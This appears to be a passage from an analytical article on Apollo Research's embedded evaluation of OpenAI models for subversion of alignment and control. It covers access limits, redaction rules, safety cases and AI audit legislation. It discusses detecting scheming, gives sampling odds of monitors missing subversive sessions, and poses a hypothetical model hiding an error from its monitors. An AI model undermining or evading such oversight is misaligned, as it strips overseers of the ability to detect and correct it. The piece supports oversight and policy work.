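Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims to find out whether models attempt subversion, which here means undermining the methods developers use to align and control the model or its successors.

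1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to make these claims confidently to continue safely. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends starting from the developer's claims, which gives the evaluator something definite to confirm or refute. A vague claim, such as that a model is "well aligned", is much harder to prove wrong.

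Apollo will work in two stages and publish a report on each. The first covers training, and the second covers the other three claims. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, records of how staff intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. It will also provide computing power for Apollo's own tests and researchers who can explain the material.

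If subversive reasoning would not be detectable, finding none in the tests or the logs is much weaker evidence that there was none. Apollo should probably settle the fourth claim before drawing conclusions about the second and third, although all three belong to the same stage.

The third claim is the hardest to support. A single example would refute it, but confirming it requires records of nearly everything the models did. Suppose that models attempted subversion in five unrelated sessions, and that Apollo receives the records of a random fifth of all sessions. The chance that it misses all five is

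0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

With records of four-fifths of the sessions, the chance would be

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

Both figures depend on Apollo recognising any subversion it sees and on the sample being random. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR's Hugging Face investigation was not random.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and how well readers can judge them. Even with the evidence redacted, a report that training encouraged subversion would alert readers to a problem, but they would have to trust Apollo if it reported that training did not encourage it.

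Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what an employee says on her word alone. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that her team once saw a model hide an error from its monitors and never recorded the incident. Apollo can look for independent proof, such as the model's transcript, or ask OpenAI to formally attest that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what she said.

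This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also makes the company the judge of testimony about itself when no document exists. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a useful safeguard, since a report listing six refused attestations would embarrass OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | Material relevant to four claims, for agreed models and periods | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
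| To publish | No approval needed; redactions in narrow categories | Own conclusions; OpenAI may have evidence redacted, and employee statements need attestation or independent proof | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models; wide grounds for redaction |
| To stop | No such power announced | No such power announced | No such power announced, but a board committee gets the unredacted findings |

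### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that the company would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements don't meet that pledge. He also finds it telling that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Transluce's access, at least, falls short of the pledge, since Transluce states that it is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

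Critics also object to the scope. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, for particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons, or to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI also selects the authorised employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR.

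The restriction on contacts matters because an evaluator can request a document only if it knows the document exists, and it often learns this by talking to someone who wasn't on the official list. The people OpenAI selects may be honest and still not know what happened on another team.

Employees may also be careful about what they say. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three told the company's oversight bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal, including with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive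 information*. Whoever is right, OpenAI employees now have reason to hesitate before telling Apollo anything that isn't in an approved document.

OpenAI responds that this is a first phase, that the access is deep enough for assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", and that further embedded work will follow. It has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it could make the company look bad. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the details aren't final. OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, but it is too early to say that the company has abandoned it.

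The results will take time too. In early December, the news about Apollo's pilot was still about its terms. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at a group called Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If that happens, the most useful part of Apollo's reports may be the list it has promised of questions it couldn't assess.

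### Who can halt a stage

The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the companies and evaluators describe them, provide for access and reports, but don't require anyone to wait for a report before starting the next training run or releasing a model. Apollo's work has two successive stages, but OpenAI can keep training whatever Apollo reports after the first.

Apollo tells developers that assessments during training add little burden because they run alongside the training and needn't delay a release. It suggests that, at first, they probably shouldn't be tied to the release schedule at all. That will help persuade companies to take part, but for an assessment to stop anything, a company would at some point have to agree to wait for the results.

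Transluce has the most direct access to people with power. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive its full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, so a sufficiently alarming report could lead to a halt, but the directors would make that decision.

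In September 2026, OpenAI itself proposed that safety cases should come before further large training runs, which would be closer to a gate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the safety case and may not run the platform until the regulator has accepted it.

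A safety case is a developer's argument that it should be allowed to proceed with its plans. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would make this argument in advance, but that would amount to independent approval only if someone outside the project could reject it. Transluce will be able to read OpenAI's safety case documents, but its terms don't require Transluce's agreement before training begins.

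A safety case for training also has to deal with a model that doesn't exist yet. Before the run starts, OpenAI can describe the rewards, the monitoring and how the training environment is isolated. It can't show that tests fail to elicit subversion from the finished model, or that the model never attempted it, because nobody can determine either from the training code. A sensible safety case would cover only the first part of the run and name the checkpoints at which training pauses until someone has reviewed new evidence.

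### What the accord and the state laws require

In the voluntary White House accord, six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which amounts to a promise of assessment. The accord also provides for a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Such a committee could in principle block a release, but its approval would be internal because directors answer to the company.

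Several American states have gone further and passed laws, many of which involve independent verification organisations, the proposed licensed bodies that would check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* surveys the legislation.

| Measure | What it requires of AI developers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | The developer's own argument before further large training runs |
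| White House accord | A voluntary assessment by an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No assessment; sets up a process for designating verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | No assessment; AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |

Of the three state measures, only Illinois's requires developers to be assessed. The survey describes yearly audits of catastrophic risks, but no duty to publish an opinion or get approval for a model. A company could therefore train and release a model between audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 appeared within days of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so an annual audit might find several new models already in use.

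Under California's SB 813, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated as an evaluator. It has to demonstrate its expertise, independence and methods, and it must have its designation by 2028. Developers don't have to hire a designated organisation, but the law might still have some effect if customers or insurers start to ask for evaluations by one.

Other states are still experimenting. Connecticut has set up a pilot that can select up to five verification organisations to assess systems against the state's risk standards. Virginia has told a commission to study whether the idea is feasible. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

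The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The assessing organisations would need a licence through the Department of Commerce and would verify that developers were mitigating catastrophic risks. This would address two weaknesses of the state laws by making assessment compulsory and letting the government decide who may carry it out. However, a six-monthly assessment would not necessarily come before a particular step, as a gate must.

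Lawmakers have a good reason not to give evaluators a general veto over releases, though it applies less to narrow vetoes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions from test results about settings other than the ones tested. A law that let evaluators block releases would therefore give legal force to judgements that the evaluators themselves consider shaky. But an evaluator doesn't need to predict everything a model will do to see that half of a company's internal agents run without monitoring, and the law could require the company to fix that before its next large training run.

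The survey criticises lawmakers for concentrating on the largest developers and on catastrophes, and calls for verification to cover products in use as well. The hospital would gain more from that than from anything METR or Apollo is likely to publish. If it later considers a language model that summarises patients' notes, an embedded evaluator's report may show whether the developer's monitors worked during training, but the hospital will still have to check for itself whether the summaries leave out allergies.
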